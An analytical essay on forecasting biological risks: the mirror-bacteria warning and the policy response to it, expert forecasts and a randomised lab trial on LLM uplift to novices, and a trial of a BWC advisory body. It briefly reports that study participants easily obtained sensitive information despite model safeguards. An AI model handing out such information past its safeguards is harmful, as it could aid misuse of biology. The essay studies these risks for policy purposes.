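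Single mirror molecules already exist. Drug developers like them because the body's enzymes have trouble breaking them down, so a mirror drug can last longer and provoke a weaker immune reaction. These molecules cannot reproduce, but a mirror bacterium could, and that would make the same properties dangerous. Immune systems and the viruses that prey on bacteria both recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so both might fail to stop a mirror bacterium. Most antibiotics also depend on handedness, according to the WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). Evolution works in small steps and could not reverse every molecule at once, so such an organism could only come from a laboratory.

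### Ten to thirty years

In *Opening remarks*, slides for a workshop in Washington, Smith (2025) gives the usual estimate that scientists could plausibly create mirror bacteria in 10 to 30 years. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* puts the cost at about half a billion dollars.

The range is wide partly because two fields would both have to succeed. Chemists are making larger and larger mirror molecules, while synthetic biologists are trying to assemble an ordinary cell from non-living parts, which nobody has managed. Zhu (2025), a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, wrote in *Nature* that his group needed nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. In 2016 the group began work on a simplified mirror ribosome, a version of the machinery that cells use to make proteins, and in 2025 it was still years from finishing.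 A whole bacterium would need hundreds or thousands of mirror components, all correctly folded and assembled.

The date also depends on funding. If funders refuse to support the work, the date moves further away, but research on mirror drugs could bring it closer even if nobody is trying to build an organism. This makes the forecast hard to check, because if there are no mirror bacteria in 2055, the estimate may have been wrong or the warning may have worked. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who signed the warning, was more worried about the near term. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* quotes him as saying that someone "sufficiently mischievous" could already start from published work. That person would still be far from completing an organism.

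### How the authors came together

In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists spent four days in Virginia choosing ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation to fund. Mirror bacteria were a favourite. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute in California, recalled that everybody there "thought this was cool" and that nobody in the room was an immunologist or a specialist in infectious disease (Ornes, 2026, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*). The foundation awarded $4 million that year to a group that wanted to design and build mirror cells, and Chinese and European funders supported related work.

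The concern about mirror life began at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. It had been collecting research on catastrophic biological risks since about 2016, and someone in its biosecurity group suggested looking at mirror life. In 2019 the organisation began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had pioneered CRISPR gene drives and then argued for limits on their use. Esvelt grew more worried as he read about immunity and microbial predators. Over dinner in February 2022, he described the problem to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Relman found none, and neither did the ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists he then consulted.

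Through late 2023 and early 2024, a growing group of scientists tried to disprove the idea that mirror cells would threaten life on Earth. Glass and the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak became its co-chairs, and its members included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had shared the 2019 grant. According to Ornes, the specialists had each known only part of the problem. Chemists hadn't followed progress on synthetic cells, and biologists hadn't realised how large the mirror molecules had become. Glass said he began to feel ill as he saw where much of his last twenty years' work might lead.

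Scientists rarely argue against building something they had hoped to build themselves, especially a decade or more before it is possible. The warning was unusually credible because several of its authors were giving up a project of their own. However, a funder outside the field started the inquiry, and Adamala has said she is embarrassed that she wasn't the first to raise the risks.

In 1992, after chemists made the first mirror protein, two scientists at Purdue University had already written to *Science* to warn that mirror organisms would have "built-in immunity" to attack from normal life. Relman told Ornes that synthetic biologists did not seriously consider the threat, because a mirror microbe seemed so far beyond the work on proteins. No one published a thorough analysis for another 32 years.

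### What the authors asked for

That analysis appeared in December 2024 as a short article in *Science* and a 299-page technical report. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024) reports that most of its 38 authors were sceptical at first. They concluded that mirror bacteria would probably evade many natural predators and many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

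The scientists did not think laboratory safeguards would be enough. Researchers could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient that exists only in the laboratory, which would reduce the danger from an accident. But someone who wanted to cause harm could remove this safeguard, or use the same method to make a bacterium without it. Drugs and resistant crops might protect some people and fields, but nobody could protect whole ecosystems. The benefits of making mirror bacteria seemed small by comparison, because chemists can make mirror molecules without them.

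| What the authors recommended | Kind of work |
|---|---|
| Do not permit or fund | Research that aims to create mirror bacteria |
| Prevent | Making a full mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins sufficient for a cell |
| Consider | Monitoring purchases of mirror DNA components; new laws and regulations |
| Continue | Mirror molecules for medicine and research; most work on synthetic cells |

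The scientists also wanted open, international research on how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, as long as nobody built a mirror bacterium or its key precursors. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had withheld its list of molecules as an information hazard. The mirror life scientists could publish a long analysis at less risk because nobody could yet build the organism.

### How strong is the evidence?

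Nobody can study a mirror bacterium without making one, so the argument that it would be dangerous rests on experiments with single molecules and on what biologists know about ordinary bacteria. Critics have focused on glycans, the sugar-based molecules that coat cells. Glycans occur in nature in both left- and right-handed forms, and immune systems can recognise both, so a mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger immune reaction than a mirror protein does alone.

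Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh who co-wrote the paper, was also skeptical at first, because he knew that mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. But other immune cells first have to detect an invader and take hold of it, using molecules that are themselves chiral. Adamala and colleagues cite experiments in which mirror proteins resisted the processing that normally leads to antibodies. These experiments are good evidence about proteins, but they don't show how the body would react to a whole bacterium covered in glycans.

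Other scientists doubt the problem deserves so much attention. Andrew Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas, told Ornes that it was "about position 382 on my list" of possible harms to humanity, although he wanted the discussion to continue. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell, told Cara (*How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, 2026) that nobody knows whether mirror organisms would be viable or competitive outside very controlled conditions.

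The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises a two-day workshop held in Washington in September 2025, where supporters and critics of the warning discussed the evidence. One member of the planning committee said that significant evidence needed to assess the threat was lacking, and another wanted a research agenda to narrow the gap between experts. Michael Imperiale, the virologist who had advised BWC delegates on synthetic biology in 2018, suggested weighing an experiment's benefits against its risks. Gerald Epstein of RAND objected that this would not be enough if there was a credible risk of ending multicellular life. Imperiale agreed that no benefit could justify a clearly catastrophic risk, but this didn't resolve the dispute because the critics doubt that the risk is that clear.

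Scientists could do much of the missing research safely. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, said in Tom Ireland's *Danger in the mirror* (2026) that with a laboratory and some money, it shouldn't be hard to test whether immune systems would detect mirror bacteria. His centre has listed experiments that would not bring anyone closer to building such bacteria. Its computer simulations suggested that few existing antibiotics would work against them. The critics of the AI chemistry experiment had no comparably safe way to get better evidence.

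### Where to stop

Few people in this dispute want to build mirror life. Even Zhu, the most prominent critic of the proposed limits, wrote that it should be uncontroversial to prohibit creating organisms that could endanger health or the environment. The dispute is mostly about how far research may go short of creating such organisms, particularly research on the mirror ribosome.

Adamala thinks that once scientists had a mirror ribosome, the path to a self-replicating organism would be fairly straightforward. Zhu sees a large gap between the two and expects a mirror ribosome to speed up drug discovery. He has a stake in the question because his laboratory is trying to make one, but he also knows better than most how difficult the work is. Although Ellington has doubts about the danger, he told the Washington workshop that a mirror ribosome might be a red line. Fady would rather nobody made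 one, but could accept it for manufacturing outside cells if nobody then put it into an organism or a synthetic cell. The article in *Science* didn't single out the ribosome, so people who accept all its recommendations can still disagree about whether to make one.

Zhu also argued that banning work because of distant dangers would be like banning alternating current long before anyone had electrified a city. He proposed a later checkpoint, when someone first assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts. He believes governments would still have time to act then, because a mirror version would be much harder to build. A later checkpoint would protect useful research for longer, but it assumes governments can act quickly once it is reached. BWC states discussed genome editing for eight years without reaching a joint conclusion. Adamala and colleagues want the barriers in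 place early, so that anyone trying to build a mirror bacterium would still face several difficult, expensive and slow steps.

Alta Charo, a law professor who has worked on rules for human genome editing, cautioned the workshop more generally that a moratorium without criteria for ending it is really a prohibition. Some early bans on human cloning, she said, were so badly worded that they covered ordinary laboratory work. She also recalled that a 2016 US threat assessment listed gene editing among weapons of mass destruction, and that later assessments eventually dropped the subject. The scientists who warned about mirror life would lift their objection if "compelling evidence" showed that there was no extraordinary danger, but their article doesn't specify what evidence would be enough.

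### From *Science* to governments

The scientists began briefing officials before they published because, Glass told Ornes, they "were trying to not blindside anybody." Relman spoke to policymakers at the White House and to the National Security Agency. Glass said the group had also briefed the United Nations, the British and Singaporean governments and Brazilian research funders, and had reached the Chinese government indirectly.

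Britain's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, chaired a round table in January 2025, the month after the scientists published their warning. The notes, in the UK Government's *Mirror life* (2025), are explicitly not government policy. Participants wanted a clear distinction between mirror components and anything able to replicate itself, so that regulation would not hold back useful research.

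| Date | Who responded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | UK Government Office for Science | Round table and published notes |
| February 2025 | Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers, after a meeting at Asilomar, California | Statement against creating mirror life unless research shows it would not pose severe risks |
| July 2025 | UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee | Draft report recommending a precautionary global moratorium |
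| September 2025 | US National Academies | Workshop, with no attempt at consensus |
| February 2026 | World Health Organization | Questions and answers for a general audience |
| March 2026 | UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board | Brief calling for international action |

There were also conferences at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 and at the University of Manchester that September. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund supported both and requested the National Academies workshop. The fund is a non-profit that grew out of the authors' group, and its donors include Coefficient Giving. Fewer institutions therefore took up the subject independently than the number of meetings suggests, although the British round table and the UNESCO committee's work did not involve the fund.

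Funders made the decisions with the most direct effect. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other philanthropic organisations said they would not pay for research leading to a mirror microbe. Britain's public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. In 2025 two of the authors wrote for Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. They didn't think this was enough, because voluntary restraint by scientists cannot stop a determined extremist group.

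Some experts wanted governments to move sooner. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) reports a workshop poll in which 80 per cent said that governments should already be considering regulation and 6 per cent disagreed. People who attend a workshop on mirror life are probably more concerned about it than most.

### No treaty decision

The UNESCO committee is advisory, and its recommendation is not binding. Charo pointed out that the proposed moratorium has no enforcement mechanism. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* argued for multilateral action, such as a dedicated global forum to define "red lines", but the board can only advise.

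Two reviews of the response, published in February and April 2026, mention no decision by a treaty body and no discussion at a BWC meeting, though what experts say at side events to these meetings often goes unrecorded. Tom Ireland mentions the BWC only as a possible route to a ban, among the policy ideas from RAND's work on future scenarios. Ornes lists UNESCO, the funders and the UN board, but no treaty.

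Mirror life doesn't fit easily into the existing treaties. The BWC already bans holding a mirror bacterium as a weapon. But a company that built one to manufacture drugs would claim a peaceful purpose, and the scientists don't want anyone to build one for any purpose. BWC states could try to agree that no peaceful purpose justifies having such an organism. CWC states reached a comparable understanding about knockout chemicals in 2021, but they did so by vote, whereas BWC states decide by consensus.

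The Convention on Biological Diversity covers the danger to wild species. Its draft decision of July 2026 included work on artificial cells, which could have covered mirror cells, but the August text shortened the list of subjects and dropped artificial cells. Under the Cartagena Protocol, risk assessments normally begin when a developer applies to release an organism. That would be too late for mirror bacteria, because the main fear is that they would escape from a laboratory.

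The advantage of warning so early is that no industry would have to give up mirror organisms it already depends on. But an early warning also makes delay easy to defend. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe told Tom Ireland that many of the people involved feel it is too early to act. She wanted them to decide which signs would show that it was no longer too early, and who should watch for them. The biodiversity treaty's horizon scan could have done some of that work, but six weeks before the warning appeared, the parties had failed to renew it.

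## How well experts foresaw AI's effect on biological risk

The channels described so far all rely on experts to recognise which developments matter and roughly when they will arrive. Most warnings contain no dates or numbers, so it is hard to check whether experts can do this. AI in biology is an exception, because researchers have collected numerical forecasts about it and the outcomes of some are already known.

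The largest study of this kind, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), came from the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people make predictions. It surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories and biosecurity researchers from think tanks. According to the institute's summary, 27 of the experts had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

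Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. They then repeated the estimate for thirteen scenarios, each assuming that large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, had reached a certain ability by early 2026. For some scenarios they also considered safeguards.

| What the experts assumed | Median estimate of the risk in 2028 |
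|---|---|
| Nothing in particular about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and DNA orders | 0.4% |

A yearly risk of 0.3% means about one such epidemic every 330 years, and 1.5% means about one every 67 years. Nobody will be able to check these figures in 2028, because a year without an epidemic would be consistent with both. The estimates are also not quite consistent with each other. The experts' median was higher if AI passed a written test than if half of non-experts could make the virus, although the second result should be more alarming. The estimates are a useful record of what informed people believed, but their exact values don't deserve much weight.

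The safeguards removed about nine-tenths of the added risk, but they were demanding. AI companies would have to keep the weights of their most advanced models private, so that users could not run altered copies, and protect the models against prompts designed to bypass their restrictions. Governments of major economies would have to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Some AI developers publish their weights, and Microsoft researchers have shown that screening software can miss redesigned toxins.

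### The virology test

The study's troubleshooting test was the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 279 questions about what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure or how to make it work. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, 172 of which include images. The test excludes explicitly hazardous material, so most of the knowledge it covers would be just as useful to someone developing a vaccine.

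The questions are hard partly because of their format. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of this type, in which each question has four to ten statements and an answer counts only if it identifies all the true ones. With four statements, a random guess succeeds about one time in sixteen. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could look things up, but could not ask an AI model or a colleague. They scored 21.1% on the questions without images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

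The forecasters had to predict when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on this test. The median forecast was after 2030. The institute then compared the teams with current models, working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation whose researchers helped create the test. By April 2025, o3, a model from the American company OpenAI, had already matched the top team. It also outscored 94% of individual virologists on questions in their own specialities.

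The median forecast was therefore more than five years too late. AI had probably also reached another of the thirteen abilities, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. The institute concluded that experts were underestimating what AI could already do, so a horizon scan would not have corrected the error unless someone had also tested the current models. An adviser who passed the forecast on to BWC states in early 2025 would have given them a reason to leave the subject until after their 2027 Review Conference.

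The experts' earlier estimates implied a yearly risk of around 1.5% once AI had passed the test. But when the institute surveyed a different group of 77 people in the second half of 2025, their median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the question now also counted outbreaks that cost at least a trillion dollars. This suggests that passing the test seemed less important once AI had done it, though a comparison of two different groups can't prove that anyone changed their mind.

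### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The second survey accompanied an experiment on whether AI could help beginners do hands-on laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the randomised trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025 and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' experience of the main laboratory methods. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have the internet alone.

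Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers set them five tasks. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus that doctors use in gene therapy. Together, these three resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions for reaching it. They had to choose materials from a list that included some they did not need. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

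Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, a difference far too small to show that AI had any effect.

AI may still have helped. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly on growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the others. They also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues divided the later tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the step. After the trial, the researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

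So few participants completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete them. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

### The forecasts of the trial

The institute's 77 forecasters predicted the results before they were available. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report median forecasts of 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. So forecasters had expected AI to pass the virology test much later than it did, but to help novices in the laboratory much more than it did.

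The 17 virologists were furthest from the result, with medians of 30% and 40%. The 30 superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%, and the 30 biosecurity experts fell in between. One reason may be that people who have spent years in a laboratory forget how much they once had to learn. The groups were small, and one trial can't establish that generalists are better at such forecasts. Even so, an advisory body made up only of subject specialists would have been a poor guide to this question.

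Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, now knowing the results. Their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, nine raised them and 30 left them unchanged. This modest response to a surprising result was reasonable, because the trial covered only one of the ways AI could add to the danger.

### Why the test and the trial disagree

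Test questions are clear and written by people who understand the problem. A beginner whose cell culture is dying may not know which details matter or how to describe them, and may not notice when the model's answer is wrong. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although the models could examine images. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show how to hold a pipette or what healthy cells look like.

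Zhang and colleagues found that people have trouble using AI to its full potential even when the task involves no laboratory work. They gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible. But the models often scored higher on their own than the novices did using them. Nearly 90% of participants also reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, which is a reason for caution about relying on the 0.4% estimate.

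Many people attributed the laboratory result to the novices' lack of tacit knowledge, or hands-on skill. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, published a different explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, concentrating on a part of the DNA task that needs no manual skill: choosing the right pieces and a method for joining them.

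The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct materials, but many of them had also requested incorrect ones and then used those. Rodriguez and colleagues counted only the 29 people whose final attempt could have worked. Of these, 12 succeeded, a success rate of 41% for the manual part of the task, compared with 21% under the original count. The 29 may have been more capable than the rest, so the higher rate may not apply to everyone. Still, wrong advice explains at least part of the failure, and AI companies can correct it more easily than a lack of manual skill.

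SecureBio's scientists also argue that tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than people assume. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) distinguish routine techniques, which people can learn in days or weeks, from the ability to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years to develop. They believe the simplest forms of misuse need only the routine skills. The trial gives them some support, because more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which the organisers had expected to be difficult. But nearly everyone in both groups failed to complete the whole sequence, even with a stocked laboratory and the tasks already separated for them.

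### Newer models without a newer trial

The models in the trial are now more than a year old. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle badly written questions better. The researchers think a new trial might find a larger benefit, but in November 2026 they still described such trials as future work. The forecasters were more cautious. After seeing the first result, they predicted that 7% of an AI-assisted group would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030.

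Written tests cannot fill the gap for much longer. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), found that many existing test questions no longer reveal much about what has changed between models. Recent gains were mostly on the hardest questions, which the researchers considered more relevant to real dangers.

Automation could also reduce how much a beginner needs to do by hand. In 2026 scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn a written request into an experiment and direct the equipment. Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some equipment failures. AutoDNA's builders demonstrated it on DNA and related molecules, not living cells, and did not test whether a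 beginner could use it for something dangerous.

Luca Righetti, who worked on both the forecasting study and the novice trial, wants a new laboratory trial about every six months. In a 2026 post for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, he put the cost of the novice trial at $1.9 million. He considers the need for skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, since the trial took four people more than a year. AI companies released four new leading models while it was running. He also says trials with trained scientists would be harder to run, because there are fewer people to recruit and success is harder to define. Those trials may matter more, however, since a trained scientist has fewer gaps for AI to fill.

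### Looking back at two horizon scans

Horizon scans are harder to check than forecasts because they seldom predict a definite event. Two well-known scans of bioengineering are old enough to check. Wintle, Boehm and colleagues (2017) asked 27 people from Britain and the United States to suggest developments that few outsiders had heard of for *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*. The group scored 70 suggestions, discussed about half of them at a workshop, and scored those again to choose 20. The biodiversity treaty's experts later used a similar scoring method. Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2020) repeated the exercise with 38 people from 13 countries for *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*.

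Nobody seems to have published an independent check of either list. Kemp and colleagues looked back briefly at the 2017 scan and described progress on four of its 20 subjects. They also cited a review of a similar method in health care, which found that 14 of 18 predictions had been accurate. Some entries on the lists can now be compared with events.

| Entry | Scan | When it was expected to matter | What happened |
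|---|---|---|---|
| Human genome editing | 2017 | Within 5 years | He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018 |
| Adaptable technologies against new pandemics | 2017 | After more than 10 years | Developers used them for COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 |
| Automated design and testing | 2017 | In 5 to 10 years | Scientists in Shanghai described AutoDNA in 2026 |
| Designing proteins by function | 2020 | Within 5 years | Researchers reported designed proteins against snake toxins in 2025 |

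Judging by these four entries, the scan's subjects were well chosen, though the entries are not a random sample. The timing was less reliable. The most serious error concerned the pandemic technologies, which the world needed about seven years before the earliest date the scan had suggested. Wintle and colleagues had warned that their time categories were "subjective and fuzzy", and an entry such as protein design has no single date of arrival.

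The omissions are more worrying for anyone who wants to rely on scanning. Neither list has an entry for language models that can advise a beginner, although the 2017 scan did expect automation to reduce the need for specialist skills. Neither names mirror life. The 2017 group came close in its entry on microbes with an altered genetic code, which it feared could become invulnerable and spread unchecked. The 2020 scan expected computers to help design proteins. By August 2026 scientists were using AI to design new viruses, as Pappas reported in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?*

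### What an adviser could tell states

At the end of 2026, an adviser could confidently tell BWC delegates that leading AI models answer practical questions about virology better than most virologists. In a trial, help from mid-2025 models made no detectable difference to how many novices finished a demanding series of laboratory tasks, though the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. Nobody has published a comparable result for current models. Neither the test score nor the trial settles whether a chatbot could enable people to make a virus.

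An expert who gives delegates a single number for the risk should also give them the spread. The median forecast in the second survey was 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or lower and another quarter put it at 1% or higher, a 200-fold difference. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* used past cases and other evidence to model attacks by a single person. It estimated that the yearly risk of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI helped with planning and enabled another tenth of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. This increase is similar in size to the survey's, which is mildly reassuring about the method, but the model also drew on expert opinion, so it is only partly independent.

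States can act before the disagreement is settled. Screening DNA orders would make misuse harder however much AI helps novices, and would also hinder attackers who don't use AI. More costly measures could depend on future evidence. The forecasters said they would roughly double their estimate of the risk if a new trial found that 25% of people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of people without it. Governments could decide now how they would respond to such a result. Righetti advises AI companies to have safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed, because safeguards take months to build, and national laws usually take longer.

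An adviser would also need to know what companies can do with unpublished data. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company, attributed large improvements in its software to data and methods it has not published. University scientists on an advisory panel could not test that software, so they would have to rely on what the company chose to tell them.

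## A trial run of a scientific advisory body for the Biological Weapons Convention

In late 2023 and early 2024, the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP), the global network of science academies, ran a trial of a scientific advisory body for the BWC, with AI as the subject. The US National Academies helped to organise it. BWC states were discussing a body with two tiers, one open to experts from every state party and one limited in size, so the organisers held a separate meeting to simulate each tier. The scientists who took part wrote down what they thought AI could and could not do in biology as of February 2024. Later events have confirmed some of those judgements and made others out of date.

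### From an online discussion to Trieste

The organisers held the first meeting online twice on 14 November 2023 to suit different time zones. According to the InterAcademy Partnership's *Towards a Scientific Advisory Body for the Biological Weapons Convention*, it involved more than 75 experts from 40 countries. The meeting stood in for the open tier, although people could attend only by invitation. The aim was to turn a very broad topic, the possible benefits and risks of AI for biosecurity, into questions that a smaller group could handle in two days.

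The smaller group met in Trieste, Italy, on 27 and 28 February 2024. It had 38 participants from 32 countries, and another 20 people observed online. Both meetings followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not say who said it.

Peter McGrath of IAP chaired the Trieste meeting, with vice-chairs from Uganda, Trinidad and Tobago, the United States and Switzerland. The Swiss vice-chair, Cédric Invernizzi, had co-written the 2022 article on AI-designed toxic chemicals. The two rapporteurs came from Iran and Argentina. Jonathan Forman, of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, played the science adviser, who drafts the report. The organisers also assigned someone the role of the Implementation Support Unit. Participants wore personal name tags as a reminder that they spoke for themselves, not for a country.

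The InterAcademy Partnership's *Proof of Concept Meeting on a BWC Scientific Advisory Body* (2024), the organisers' own assessment, lists five procedural matters they wanted to clarify.

| Procedure | What the organisers did |
|---|---|
| Choosing a topic | Picked AI themselves, because it was attracting worldwide attention in 2023 |
| Choosing experts | Looked for scientific credentials first, then balanced regions, gender and career stage |
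| Setting the agenda | Began with a broad online discussion and followed it with a smaller meeting |
| Writing the report | Had the science adviser draft it overnight, then revised it with the participants |
| Being open | Let diplomats and other scientists observe, by invitation |

They estimated that a real advisory board would need about a month to produce such a report.

In Trieste the participants heard three briefings on AI and then split into two groups, which discussed the same four questions. Two were about how AI could help or harm biotechnology and international cooperation, and two were about how it could help or harm security. This gave equal time to the states that mainly want warnings and to those that also want a share of the benefits. The organisers concluded that the open tier "identifies and refines topics" for the smaller one, but it did not refine the topic much in this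 trial. The questions were hardly narrower than the topic of the November meeting, and the Trieste discussions raised many of the same issues.

The participants informally endorsed the final report, the InterAcademy Partnership's *Exploring possible impact of AI on Biosecurity and International Cooperation* (2024), which deliberately contains no recommendations. That was reasonable for a two-day meeting that no government had asked for advice. It also meant the group did not have to agree on what to recommend, which is the part of an adviser's work most likely to divide it.

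### What the group concluded

The group singled out protein design as having "immediate relevance" to the BWC. Software that designs proteins for use as drugs could also design toxins. The participants were also concerned about prions, misfolded proteins that cause fatal brain diseases by making normal proteins misfold. They thought that someone might use AI to redesign a known pathogen to infect a new species.

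The experts stressed that AI produces only a digital design. Making the organism or toxin still takes a laboratory, production equipment and skilled people. They knew of no reported attempt to develop a biological weapon with AI, and worried that attention to AI might distract governments from older, more likely threats. The Netherlands had made a similar point about genome editing in 2018.

Much of the discussion was about the benefits of AI, which could help screen DNA orders, trace the source of an outbreak and summarise states' yearly declarations, if states were willing to put these in a shared digital format. Some participants expected AI to narrow the gap between richer and poorer countries, while others expected it to widen the gap. The final report includes both views and explains that the optimistic one left out the cost of running the systems, which is more informative for a delegate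 than a compromise sentence would be.

The group made no formal recommendations but suggested three next steps. A temporary working group of virologists, microbiologists, biochemists and AI specialists could study protein design and related developments. A primer for diplomats could explain what AI tools do, where they fail, and what it takes to turn a design into a physical product. Any future advisory body could keep AI permanently on its agenda because the technology was changing quickly.

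Nobody at the BWC could appoint the working group, whereas the OPCW had its own group on AI at work within a year of the Trieste meeting. BWC delegates did get something like the primer in the online *Technical Briefs series on emerging technologies and the Biological Weapons Convention*, which UNIDIR and the Implementation Support Unit now run for them. One session in November 2025, *How can the Biological Weapons Convention address the dual-use challenges*, covered AI tools for designing molecules and engineering organisms.

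The InterAcademy Partnership (IAP) presented the trial to states in Geneva on 11 December 2024, more than nine months after the Trieste meeting, at a side event during a session of the Working Group. IAP's news item about the event, *BWC*, reports that 26 people attended in person and more than 50 online. Delegates from Iran and Pakistan, two countries that had often been wary of scientific reviews, asked the speakers what an advisory body would do.

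### A virus written by a computer

The Trieste group listed "protein design tools not scaling to higher complexity systems such as viruses and microbes" among the limits of AI in February 2024. A designer can test a protein by itself, but the genes of a virus have to work together, and a single mutation can make the whole virus useless.

A year later, in March 2025, a committee of the US National Academies, IAP's partner in the trial, went further. *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025) reported the committee's finding that no available AI tool could design a novel virus and that no known biological data set could train one to do so.

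In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the non-profit Arc Institute posted a preprint, *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, that described the first working viruses with genomes written by AI. Bacteriophages are viruses that infect bacteria and are harmless to people. A genome language model learns from DNA much as a chatbot learns from text, by finding patterns in the order of the letters. It can then write a complete new sequence.

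The researchers used two such models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, with ΦX174, a small phage that infects the gut bacterium *E. coli*, as the template. Semafor's *AI-designed viruses mark step toward AI-generated life* (2025) reports that 16 of the 302 designs produced working phages. Three of the 16 outcompeted the template. *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, by King, Driscoll and colleagues, also reports in its *Science* version (6 August 2026) that one phage used a DNA-packaging protein only distantly related to the template's. Mixtures of the new phages killed bacteria that had become resistant to ΦX174, which could help treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

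The Trieste sentence is still literally correct, because King and colleagues used whole-genome models, not protein design tools. But a diplomat would have taken it to mean that AI could not design a virus, and that was out of date within nineteen months. Evo's developers released its first version the same week the Trieste group met. The National Academies committee's broader statement was out of date after only six months. In its defence, the committee was mainly worried about viruses that could cause an epidemic, and a phage cannot infect people.

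Both groups expected AI to improve. The Trieste participants wrote that some limits might become less constraining, and the committee wanted agencies to monitor new data sets and capabilities. But a BWC delegate had no specific sign to watch for. If the advisers had added that a working AI-designed phage would be the first evidence that the limit was weakening, she would have known that she needed new advice when one was reported in September 2025.

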